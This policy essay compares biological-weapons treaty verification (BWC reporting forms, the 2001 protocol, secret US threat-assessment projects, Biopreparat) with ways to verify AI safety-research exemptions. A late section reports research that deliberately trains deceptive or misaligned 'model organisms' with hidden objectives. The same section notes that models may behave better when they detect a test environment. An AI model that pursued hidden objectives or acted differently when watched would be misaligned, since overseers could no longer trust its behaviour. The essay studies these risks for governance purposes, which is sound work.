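| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its computing power, and what safety research it publishes | The share is measurable, but the label depends on purpose |
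| Pause with all computing power serving customers | That none of it trains or improves models | Finding hidden training |
| Pause with the freed computing power going to safety research | That capability research has stopped and "safety compute does safety research" | Judging the purpose of each project |
| Only older models for capability research | Which model that research uses | Identifying the model is easy, but deciding what counts as capability research is not |
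| A larger safety share, taken from customers | The same as for minimum shares | The same as for minimum shares |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Nobody can measure it directly |

The pause that devotes all computing power to customers is probably the easiest to verify, because a regulator can check for a kind of activity without considering its purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But this pause also stops safety research. A treaty exemption for alignment research would make an otherwise simple rule much harder to enforce, because somebody would have to decide which training jobs qualified.

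Gan makes the same distinction between measuring computation and classifying it. Regulators can detect and count computing power, but telling safety research from capability research "is harder". Inspecting the equipment helps little, because the same chip can be used to test a model for deception and then to train a stronger one. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use.

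In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. An auditor with access to the company's records could have measured a 20% share, but would still have had to decide whether an improved version of training on human feedback counted as alignment, since it might also make the company's products better.

For some alignment work, an inspector could use the amount of computation as evidence of purpose, as with the mask tests. Suppose a laboratory declares that it will test a model of 100 billion parameters for deception in 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the tests should need about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the laboratory used a thousand times as much computation, the inspector would have good reason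 to ask what else it had been doing.

The same check would be much less useful for research on new training methods. A mask maker knows roughly how much agent a test requires, so an inspector can tell when a laboratory has made too much. But nobody knows how many experiments it will take to find a reliable way to make a powerful model honest. A laboratory that used ten times its forecast might be hiding capability research, or it might have found the problem harder than expected.

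## How biological defence work is declared without inspections

Members of the BWC are supposed to send each other forms every year, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, defence programmes and vaccine plants. These forms are the convention's only formal tool for openness, and nobody is responsible for checking them. A government that studies anthrax to develop a vaccine does not have to admit international inspectors or tell anyone how much anthrax it holds.

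The mass balance that chemical inspectors draw up would not help much in biology. Sarin stocks shrink with use, but bacteria multiply, so a laboratory could grow kilograms from one declared vial and destroy them before inspectors arrived. Training methods and finished models are hard to track for the same reason.

### What governments report

At their 1986 review conference, members agreed to exchange information to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The exchange first covered high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. In 1991 they added defence programmes, past programmes, legislation and vaccine plants. They dropped the form on contacts in 2011 and have not revised the others since.

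The table follows *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva that collects the forms. Several of the gaps come from members' proposals for improving the forms, and the rest are inferences from what the forms cover.

| Form | What governments report | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialize in work related to the convention | Most laboratories with lower safety standards |
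| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes and facilities | Amounts of each agent, and possibly civilian programmes and military work abroad, which the form does not clearly cover |
| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern | Outbreaks the government considers normal |
| C | Efforts to encourage publication of research | The content of unpublished research |
| E | Laws and regulations | Descriptions of what the laws require, and exports of genetically modified organisms |
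| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Evidence that an offensive programme has ended |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | Plants that make vaccines for animals |

Part 2 of Form A matters most for the protective exemption. There, a government summarizes its defence programme's aims, main lines of research and funding. For each major facility, it gives the location, laboratory space at each safety level, number of staff, budget, publication policy and kinds of microbe or toxin studied. It does not have to list individual experiments or explain why they were necessary. A reader could learn that a laboratory works on plague without learning whether its staff are making the bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

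More detailed forms might not produce more information overall. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) points out that extra questions could lead fewer governments to reply, while simpler forms could attract more but less valuable replies. Japan has promoted a compromise in which a government starts with the forms it can complete and adds the others later.

### Who sends the forms and who reads them

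Only 17 governments submitted returns in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003, and first reached half of the membership in 2021, when 92 reported. It rose to 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, the BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108 returns for that year, out of 189 members, and expected another record.

Much of the recent growth came from governments reporting for the first time. The number of governments that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, after the unit had trained officials from most member states. Some of these officials could not complete the forms, even if they were willing, because they had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries.

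The totals understate how much of the world's defence work the returns cover. Nine governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Russia, reported every year from 1987 to 2021, and China missed only the first two years. But North Korea, which the United States accuses of having an offensive programme, reported only once in that period.

Regular reporting is also poor evidence of honesty. The Soviet Union submitted its forms from the beginning, while it was running its huge offensive programme. The United States also reported every year, but left out secret defence projects that journalists revealed in 2001. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list doubts about accuracy and completeness among the system's main weaknesses, along with low participation, little analysis and restricted access. Outsiders can sometimes catch an omission by comparing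 a state's forms with published papers or budgets, but they cannot confirm that the forms are complete.

A government can choose to let only other members read its return. About 65% did so in 2025, which left about 36 of the first 102 returns open to the public. Between 2017 and 2021, 35 to 40% of returns were public, so the growth in reporting has not raised the share that the public can read.

Even officials with access to all the returns seldom read them. Daniel Feakes, the head of the unit, described a survey of about 60 people at a 2024 workshop for the national officials responsible for the convention. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), 29% never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, and 7% did so regularly. Feakes cautioned that the sample was not representative, but the respondents' work involved the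 forms. Of those surveyed, 77% saw value in members discussing the returns together.

The unit cannot fill the gap, because members have not authorized it to analyse the returns. In 2022 they agreed to increase its staff from three to four. Until 2006, United Nations officials simply printed all the returns in one document, typically more than 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages. An online platform has since made the forms easier to search and translate, but nobody is responsible for asking a government why its answers contradict those it gave the year before.

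Feakes told members that the forms were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". They have been more useful within governments. To complete one, a health ministry may have to ask the defence ministry and universities what laboratories they run, and may discover work that it should have been supervising.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members had a chance to replace this arrangement with compulsory declarations and visits. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol the following year. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned the disputed drafts into a compromise text of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required governments to declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new inspectorate would have visited some of the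 declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. The U.S. government argued that the protocol would endanger defence and commercial secrets while doing little to catch countries that cheated.

The worry about defence secrets was reasonable, because an inspector at a defence laboratory might learn which diseases a country could not yet detect or treat, information an attacker would want. Supporters of the protocol replied that the host would control what inspectors saw, as it does under the CWC. American chemical defence laboratories already admitted OPCW inspectors on those terms.

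Drug companies feared that visitors would learn how they made their products. Supporters again pointed to the host's control over access and to the OPCW's experience in the chemical industry. This answer was weaker for biology, because a few cells on a swab could let a competitor grow a company's production strain. Visits without sampling would have reduced this risk but given inspectors less evidence.

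Detecting cheating was the hardest problem. A small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes with ordinary equipment, and a government with a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to declare it. Supporters accepted that visits could not prove a country innocent, but argued that they would make cheating harder. A government that hid a weapons laboratory in a declared site would risk a visit. If it used an undeclared site and foreign intelligence found it, the missing declaration would itself be a violation, and other members could demand an explanation without proving that anyone had made a weapon.

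Meeting one American objection tended to strengthen another, because stricter limits on access would protect more secrets but make violations harder to find. American negotiators had sought some of the limits that weakened the text. The United States was probably right that the protocol would not have detected a careful cheat, but neither would the alternative, a set of voluntary forms that gave other members no right to visit anything.

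In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The review conference under way at the time adjourned for a year and never adopted a final declaration. CBW Events argues that the group could have continued if its work had not required consensus, since several delegations wanted to go on without the United States.

### The current working group

The working group that members set up in 2022 is considering seven topics, including verification and confidence-building, and it too decides by consensus. At the end of its August 2026 session, members had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This agreement is provisional and binds no member if the report as a whole fails.

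The section on confidence-building measures was among the parts settled in August. Russia wanted members to consider its proposals for new forms, while others wanted to encourage voluntary measures, such as inviting foreign experts to see a laboratory. Some governments think these invitations distract from compulsory verification, while others see them as a way to test methods that inspectors might use later. The agreed text is meant to balance the two approaches.

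The draft would create another working group to discuss verification, and in August members were still arguing over whether any resulting arrangement could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned. However, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join a US-led initiative to use AI in monitoring the convention. Software could compare thousands of pages of returns with scientific papers, but somebody would still need the authority to follow up a discrepancy.

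Disagreement over procedure alone can stop the members from acting. Their annual meeting in December 2025 was due to last three days but closed on the first. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the meeting could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and CBW Events noted that none explicitly supported Russia's position.

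The working group opened its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026. In a message that day, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The next review conference, due in 2027, will decide what to do with the group's recommendations. The group's chairman has warned that if that conference only starts another process, members may have to wait until the 2032 conference to implement the results.

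### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia used both of the Biological Weapons Convention's procedures for suspected violations. It called for consultation among members under Article V and filed a complaint with the United Nations Security Council under Article VI.

From 2005, the United States helped Ukraine secure its collections of dangerous microbes and improve its disease laboratories. The U.S. Department of Defense funded the work through a programme originally set up to secure weapons left over from the Soviet Union. Russia alleged that the laboratories were doing military biological research, and the United States and Ukraine replied that the work protected public health. In March 2022 the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but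 had no mandate to investigate.

Russia first requested a formal consultation under Article V. Members met in Geneva that September and heard both sides but did not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia made the first ever complaint under Article VI and proposed an investigation by a commission of all 15 Security Council members. On 2 November only China voted with Russia for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

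The result was a reasonable response to a false allegation, but a true allegation would probably have led to much the same result. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, so the United States could have blocked an investigation of its own programme. Russia could do the same if another country complained about Russian laboratories. The United Nations Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but cannot investigate a laboratory merely because someone suspects it.

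The vague exemption made it easy for Russia to sustain the allegation without identifying an experiment that the treaty clearly forbade. Ukrainian laboratories held dangerous microbes, and a foreign defence ministry paid for some of the work. Both facts are compatible with the purposes that the convention allows, but one would also expect them in a disguised weapons programme. Ukraine and the United States could describe the work's purpose, but they had no neutral inspectorate to confirm their account.

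Better forms would have helped only a little. Since 2020 Russia has proposed that governments report military biomedical work they carry out in other countries. Such a form might have put more information about American-funded laboratories on record before the war and made insinuations harder to sustain. But a government determined to make the accusation could have called the report false, and other members would have had no agreed way to check. Russia told the working group in 2025 that the forms should not be used to assess a state's compliance with the convention.

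### Voluntary reports on alignment research

AI laboratories or governments could exchange similar reports on their safety research, with or without a treaty. A report might list the laboratory's alignment projects, the models it studied, the computing power it used, its publication rules and any outside partners. The likely effects of such reports can be inferred from the biological record but have not been observed directly.

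Participation would probably be less of a problem than it has been for the BWC. A few companies and countries do most of the work on the most capable models, so a dozen good reports could cover much of it. Candour would be the difficulty. Describing a training method can help competitors, so companies would be tempted to report their harmless projects in full and say little about the methods that improved their models most.

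Laboratories could report some capability effects much as governments report unusual outbreaks on Form B. Before an experiment, a team could record how much it expected its safety method to improve a model's performance on a fixed set of tests. If it predicted a gain of two percentage points and found nine, it would report the difference without having to publish the method. If the margin that triggered a report were set in advance, the laboratory would have less discretion than a government using Form B, which decides for itself whether an outbreak is unusual. A team could still, even in good faith, choose tests that missed the gain. It could also invent the prediction afterwards, unless it had deposited the prediction with someone else.

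Some figures would be easier to check than their biological counterparts. Outsiders could compare a laboratory's stated computing power with its chip purchases and electricity use, though they could not tell what the chips had been used for. Detailed reports would also help employees who knew a report was untrue, because they could point to a specific false statement.

Somebody would also have to read the reports, which seldom happens with BWC returns. An AI scheme would need paid staff with permission to compare reports, ask laboratories questions and publish a list of the questions left unanswered. The staff would need to be able to revise the forms without every member's agreement, since questions written in 2011 would miss most of what AI laboratories do today.

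Voluntary reports could not show that a laboratory was using an alignment exemption honestly. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would also call it safety work in its reports, just as the Soviet Union submitted declarations while hiding its biological weapons programme. Reports also could not settle an accusation between rival governments. If China accused an American alignment centre of secretly training a forbidden system, it could dismiss years of reassuring American reports. Settling the dispute would require a right to enter the centre and an investigating body that neither government could block.

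Such reports might be most useful before a treaty exists, while laboratories and governments are still learning which figures they can supply without revealing secrets. Switzerland has suggested that BWC members consider turning some of their voluntary forms into binding declarations if they ever agree on verification. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise require declarations on the questions that laboratories had already shown they could answer, and use inspections to check the most important answers.

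## Making a threat in order to study it

The secret projects that the United States left out of its yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention were threat assessment research. In this kind of research, a defender makes or simulates a weapon, or part of one, to learn how to protect against it. It is the hardest kind of work for a protective exemption to cover. While testing masks takes only a little of an agent that already exists, threat assessment may require making the same things a weapons laboratory would, such as a new bomb or a microbe that can overcome a vaccine.

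The projects became public on 4 September 2001, when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported that American agencies had secretly copied the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to create a biological arsenal.

### Three secret projects

Clear Vision began in 1997 at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb that releases germs as a mist. It wanted to know how much damage the weapon could do, and after failing to obtain one, it had a replica built. The military contractor Battelle ran two sets of tests on the replica with simulants, harmless substitutes for the germs. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

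In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment. The agency wanted to find out whether terrorists could do the same and, according to Enemark, whether they could do it without any government noticing. This factory also produced only simulants.

Project Jefferson was a Pentagon effort to avoid being surprised by new chemical and biological weapons. Its disputed part was a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified. The scientists had reported in 1997 that the strain overcame the Russian vaccine in hamsters. The United States was giving its soldiers a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against the strain. Russian scientists repeatedly promised a sample but did not send it, so in early 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency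 started looking into making the strain itself.

Enemark writes as though the agency went on to make the strain. But on the day the story appeared, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that no work on it had yet taken place and that the Pentagon planned to go ahead after further legal reviews and briefings to Congress (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001).

| | Clear Vision | Bacchus | Jefferson anthrax plan |
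|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | CIA | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Lawyers' advice | CIA and White House lawyers called it lawful because it was defensive | None reported | Pentagon lawyers called it lawful |
| What the White House knew | Learned of it after work had started | Not told, according to former officials | Its National Security Council was due to give final approval |
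| Declared to other BWC members | No | No | No |

Officials argued about Clear Vision again after the tests ended in 2000, and this time, despite the lawyers' opinion, they could not agree. One of them told the reporters that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". Nobody briefed President Clinton on any of the projects, and nobody had the job of reviewing them together. That was a serious gap, because a bomb, a factory and a tougher strain of anthrax look much more like a weapons programme together than any of them does alone. Former officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same.

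In his 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker says the Bush administration seemed to imply that the yearly reports covered only the Defense Department's work. That might have excused the CIA's silence about Clear Vision, but it could not explain the omission of Bacchus, which a Defense Department agency had run.

### Whether the projects were lawful

Clear Vision had the weakest legal position. The CIA's lawyers relied on the agency's defensive intent, which the convention accepts as a justification for microbes and toxins but not for delivery devices. They had a better argument in the replica bomb's lack of a fuse, since a device that cannot go off is arguably not a weapon. A State Department official replied that the ban covered even a partial model. The official was probably right, because the replica was complete enough to show how the real bomb would spread germs, which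 is what the clause on delivery is about.

The American negotiator James Leonard's account of the strict rule on delivery devices counts against Clear Vision, but when the reporters described the research to him in 2001, he called it "foolish, but not illegal." He said that work on munitions could sometimes be justified if it was done openly.

Bacchus was probably lawful, though Enemark thinks it was legally questionable too, because the Pentagon had assembled everything it needed to make a biological weapon except a harmful microbe. The simulants were harmless, so the clause on agents did not prohibit them. Enemark's own reading of the clause on delivery devices makes it hard to apply to commercial equipment engineered for ordinary uses, and a factory that grows microbes does not deliver them. Leaving Bacchus out of the yearly reports made it look worse than it was.

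The legality of the Jefferson plan depended on whether a protective purpose justified the type and quantity of the agent. The plan was to make a gram or less of an existing strain to test a vaccine that soldiers were already receiving. Enemark considers this closer to permissible than the other two projects, and it seems the easiest to defend. Clarke told reporters that the convention allowed "small, limited quantities" of a known agent. Article I doesn't contain those words or require the agent to be known, but a government that invents a new strain finds it harder to name the threat it is protecting people against.

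American policy had once been stricter than these legal opinions. In December 1975, the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft issued guidelines that permitted studies of the country's vulnerability and tests of protective equipment. They did not authorize developing new pathogens or new weapons techniques to assess threats. Tucker thinks the secret projects clearly went beyond the guidelines.

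### Whether the research creates the danger

Jonathan Tucker, an arms control researcher at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, argued that threat assessment could bring about the attacks it was meant to prevent. The terrorists of the time used crude methods and familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin. A defence laboratory that engineered something more advanced would create a weapon that no terrorist had, and someone could then steal it. Tucker worried more about insiders than burglars, because a culture fits in a small vial and background checks don't catch everyone who poses a risk. By June 2004, more than 11,000 people in the United States had permission to work with the most dangerous agents.

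The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, gave this worry some support. Tucker noted that the quality of the material suggested a sender with experience in biological defence. The U.S. Justice Department later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute, who died before trial.

Tucker also doubted that defenders could guess what an enemy would build. Analysts tend to assume that an adversary would solve a technical problem as they would, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. The Americans who wrote the first US assessment of biological weapons, in 1942, made this mistake. According to Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, they had little intelligence and so reasoned from what was scientifically possible. They wrongly assumed that Germany had a biological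 weapons programme. They also assumed that enemies were studying agents and methods similar to America's, when Japan was dropping fleas infected with plague.

That assessment led to a wartime programme that cost more than $44 million. Yet the only successful vaccine it produced, against the cattle disease rinderpest, came from a project that started as pure defence, with no study of how an enemy might use the virus. By 1969 the United States had an arsenal of biological weapons but only two vaccines against such weapons that were considered both safe and effective, one for anthrax and one for tularemia. This history only partly supports Tucker, because the military decided in 1950 to acquire biological weapons, so the later neglect of vaccines was not simply a result of studying threats.

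Tucker also worried about how rival governments would react. Governments cannot see each other's intentions, so they respond to each other's capabilities, and each side's defensive research gives the other a reason to do more. In a 2004 presentation, the deputy director of a new American biological defence centre summarized its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark points out that the same words would describe an offensive programme. In 2005 the State Department accused China of maintaining an offensive capability, citing, among other evidence, published studies of how bacteria survive in the air.

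There is less evidence that rivals responded by building anything. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, in Arms Control Today, described the first foreign response to the three projects as muted, although the attacks of 11 September came a week later. Neither Tucker nor Enemark identifies a country that started a programme because of the projects. Openness does not always reassure a rival. Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, even though it was genuine.

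Defenders of the research answer that estimates without experiments leave a country exposed. Intelligence about other countries' weapons is often late and unclear, and there are too many possible threats to prepare for them all. Petro and Carus argue in *Biological threat characterization research* (2005) that laboratory data would show governments which dangers are real, and so where to spend their defence money. The Bush administration also wanted to shorten the time between discovering a new threat and having a drug or vaccine against it.

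Some results support this. Okutani reports that the American centre found a threat to the water supply that a change in technical standards could remove. Officials made the change without announcing why. In 2003 a government-funded team at Saint Louis University recreated a modified mousepox virus that Australian scientists had already described, and showed that a combination of antiviral drugs worked against it in mice. This suggested that a similar treatment might control a modified smallpox virus.

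The same team then used the technique on cowpox, which can infect people. Nobody had reported a cowpox virus modified this way before, so the team had created a threat instead of responding to one. Enemark quotes the historian Susan Wright's view that without evidence of a threat there is no reasonable justification for developing such an organism.

The argument for threat assessment is therefore strongest when the threat already exists, and Tucker accepted this. He wanted the president to renounce creating new pathogens just to see what an enemy might do, but would have allowed rare tests of standard vaccines and drugs against engineered strains that other countries already had. The Jefferson plan might have qualified for this exception. For pathogens nobody has made yet, Tucker preferred treatments that work against many microbes and laboratories that could respond quickly to a new one.

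### Who reviews the defenders

By 2001, lawyers had approved both Clear Vision and the Jefferson plan, but the agencies relied largely on their own lawyers, who might feel pressure to find a way for a project to proceed. Tucker proposed a board drawn from several departments to review all such research, with reports on secret projects to the intelligence committees of Congress. He also warned that officials acting in bad faith could defeat any internal check, citing Justice Department lawyers who argued that the president could disregard laws against torture.

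The Department of Homeland Security set up a more thorough version of internal review in 2005. Under the procedure Okutani describes, every project leader fills in a 22-question checklist about the convention. Seven questions are about whether the project is intended to have a dangerous result, such as making a microbe easier to spread. The others cover the agents, the equipment, the purpose, and any connection with weapons. Analysts who do not work on the research then sort the projects by how much concern they might cause. Senior officials get a short written summary of the harmless ones and a full briefing on the most sensitive, which they must sign.

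By July 2007 the senior officials had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects. They cannot have spent long on most projects, but sorting them first directed the officials' attention to the riskiest. When the officials disagreed, the department's secretary decided. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) records the criticism that the department was still judging its own work. The White House created an interagency review group in mid-2007 but did not publish its membership or procedures.

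Disclosure would have been less burdensome than any of these arrangements. Tucker wanted the United States to list every defence project, including secret ones, in its yearly reports and to leave out only technical details that could help an attacker. A group of nongovernmental organizations had suggested in 2002 that countries could keep results confidential but should reveal the types and locations of their work. Clarke unintentionally gave this idea some support when she was asked whether the newspaper story had damaged the United States and said it had not revealed enough detail to do so.

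From 1969 until the 1990s, the US Army's infectious disease institute worked in the open. Its staff published around 100 papers a year in the 1980s, and foreign scientists came to work there. The institute worked with Argentine researchers to develop a vaccine against a haemorrhagic fever found in Argentina. A foreign government would have been much less likely to let a secret American programme test drugs on its citizens. But the institute was mostly developing treatments and did little threat assessment, so its record doesn't show that threat assessment, which is more sensitive, could have been equally open.

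### The American rules of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order came a day before an earlier policy on such work was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 28 July 2026.

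The policy bans federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to vaccines. Homeland Security's checklist had nearly the same seven, but it covered only what a project was intended to do. American policy has moved from a test of purpose towards a test of effect. A scientist who produces a dangerous microbe by accident now has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

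An independent body must review research that only might lead to one of these outcomes, and it normally has 90 days to advise the agency funding the work. A project critical to national security can get an answer within 30 days if its likely benefits exceed its risks. The policy set an October 2026 deadline for creating the body. Potentially dangerous research remains suspended until the body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance.

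Neither the ban nor the faster review contains a clear exemption for threat assessment. The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, and under it officials should weigh such benefits against the possible harm. A plan like Jefferson's would still face difficulty, because vaccine resistance is on the list. The policy probably would not cover Clear Vision and Bacchus, which used harmless simulants, even though one of them is the project most likely to have broken the convention.

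Scientists have had mixed reactions to the policy. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy calls for officials to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not prohibit it.

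### Training a misaligned model on purpose

Alignment researchers also build examples of the threats they want to prevent. A company that wants to know whether its checks would catch a deceptive model needs one to test them on, and waiting for one to appear by accident would be unwise. Researchers therefore train models to have bad aims or habits, and call them "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

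For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to please the automated system that scored its answers even where people would not have liked the result. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three worked it out. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The experiment was useful because the organizers knew the right answer, much as a mask maker knows how much sarin is in the test chamber. However, it involved only one model, which had not been trained to resist discovery in every way a more capable model might.

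Other researchers study how little it takes to make a model misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow collections of bad advice and found that the models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters.

Dangerous-capability testing instead tries to find out how much harm a model could help someone do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company trained a version of it to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks. Their *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both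 areas. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than other downloadable models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original.

This last experiment closely resembles the Jefferson plan. The researchers made a more dangerous version of something to test a defence, and they studied a threat that outsiders could soon have created. The experiment also had a definite use, because a worse result could have stopped the release.

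Tucker's objections apply to such work with varying force. An insider could steal a copy of a model trained for hacking, and the thief would not need to repeat the training. Findings can help attackers even if the model is kept secure, since a paper showing that a little training undoes a model's good behaviour is useful to anyone who wants to undo it. Mirror-imaging is also a problem, because researchers can only build the kinds of deception they have thought of, and a check that catches their test models might miss a model that became deceptive in some other way. A government would also have good reason to be suspicious if it learned that a rival was training AI to attack computer networks and calling it defence.

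The comparison is weakest for small models. A few cells of a modified microbe can multiply and spread, but a half-billion-parameter model that recommends harmful things in conversation has little ability to do any of them. Training it on ten million word fragments would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty first requires a report. Requiring advance approval for such experiments would burden students and small laboratories for very little gain in safety.

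But small models may not behave like large ones, as the experiments on human feedback showed, so researchers will want to test their methods on more capable models as well. As the models become more capable, the research is likely to become both more informative and more dangerous.

### Rules for dangerous test models

No treaty sets conditions for this work, but the three American projects suggest some by analogy, because each handled the dangerous part differently.

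| American project | Counterpart in AI research | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bacchus: a real factory making harmless simulants | Hiding a harmless aim in a model to see whether auditors can find it | Allow without approval |
| Jefferson: a known dangerous strain in a tiny amount | Strengthening an existing model's dangerous skills to see what an attacker could achieve | Allow with outside review and tight security, if attackers could soon do the same |
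| Clear Vision: a device for spreading germs | Connecting a model with bad aims and dangerous skills to real websites or networks | Ban, and require imitation websites and networks instead |

The ban in the last row is modeled on the convention's clause on delivery devices. It would make research harder, because a capable model might notice that a website was fake and behave better than it would on a real one, and researchers would need to keep testing whether the imitation was sealed off. Even so, the ban would be easier to enforce than a rule about intentions, since an inspector can check a laboratory's network connections.

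The rule for strengthening dangerous skills would be harder to apply, because somebody must decide what attackers could soon do. This is fairly clear for a model that anyone can download. For a company's most advanced unreleased model, perhaps only the company's own staff or someone who stole the model could create the dangerous version. Testing it would still be worthwhile, since the company needs to know how carefully to guard the model, but the test would create something new, as the cowpox experiment did.

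MIRI's draft treaty mentions carveouts for safety evaluations, which might cover tests of this kind, but it is unclear whether they would also cover the training that makes a model more dangerous before the test. Without permission for that training, evaluators could test the model only in its released form, and could badly underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

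## Weapons programmes run under protective or civilian cover

The American threat assessment projects were defensive, but an outsider could have mistaken them for a weapons programme. The Soviet Union and South Africa hid weapons development in laboratories that officially did peaceful or defensive work, and Western governments accuse Russia of doing the same.

Officials can conceal a weapons programme by lying about the purpose of work they acknowledge, which abuses the exemption for protective or peaceful work, or by hiding the work altogether. Tighter treaty wording makes it harder to lie about purpose, but it doesn't help anyone find a hidden laboratory.

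### The Soviet Union and Biopreparat

In 1973, Soviet leaders founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, as cover for developing biological weapons. When the BWC took effect in 1975, a Soviet diplomat declared that the country had no such weapons and was doing nothing the treaty prohibited. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the whole Soviet programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. The defence ministry funded Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff.

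These figures rely heavily on the account of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much agent the country could produce, though the capacity of the production plants later astonished Western visitors.

Biopreparat's cover depended mainly on the BWC's words "other peaceful purposes". Many of its plants also made medicines and veterinary products, some for export, which gave them a lawful reason to own their equipment. The claim of a protective purpose was more useful inside the programme. Most recruits believed they were doing ordinary research on microbes. Managers told those at the next level of secrecy that the work had a military use, but only to defend against an aggressive American programme. Only those at the third level were told the truth. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, had accepted the offer of a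 laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), he understood its real purpose only once it was running.

The first serious leak came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Officials blamed contaminated meat, moved the patients to a military hospital and kept mourners away from the funerals. By March 1980 American intelligence had accounts from four Soviet sources. The most important was a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims and knew that the symptoms did not fit the official story.

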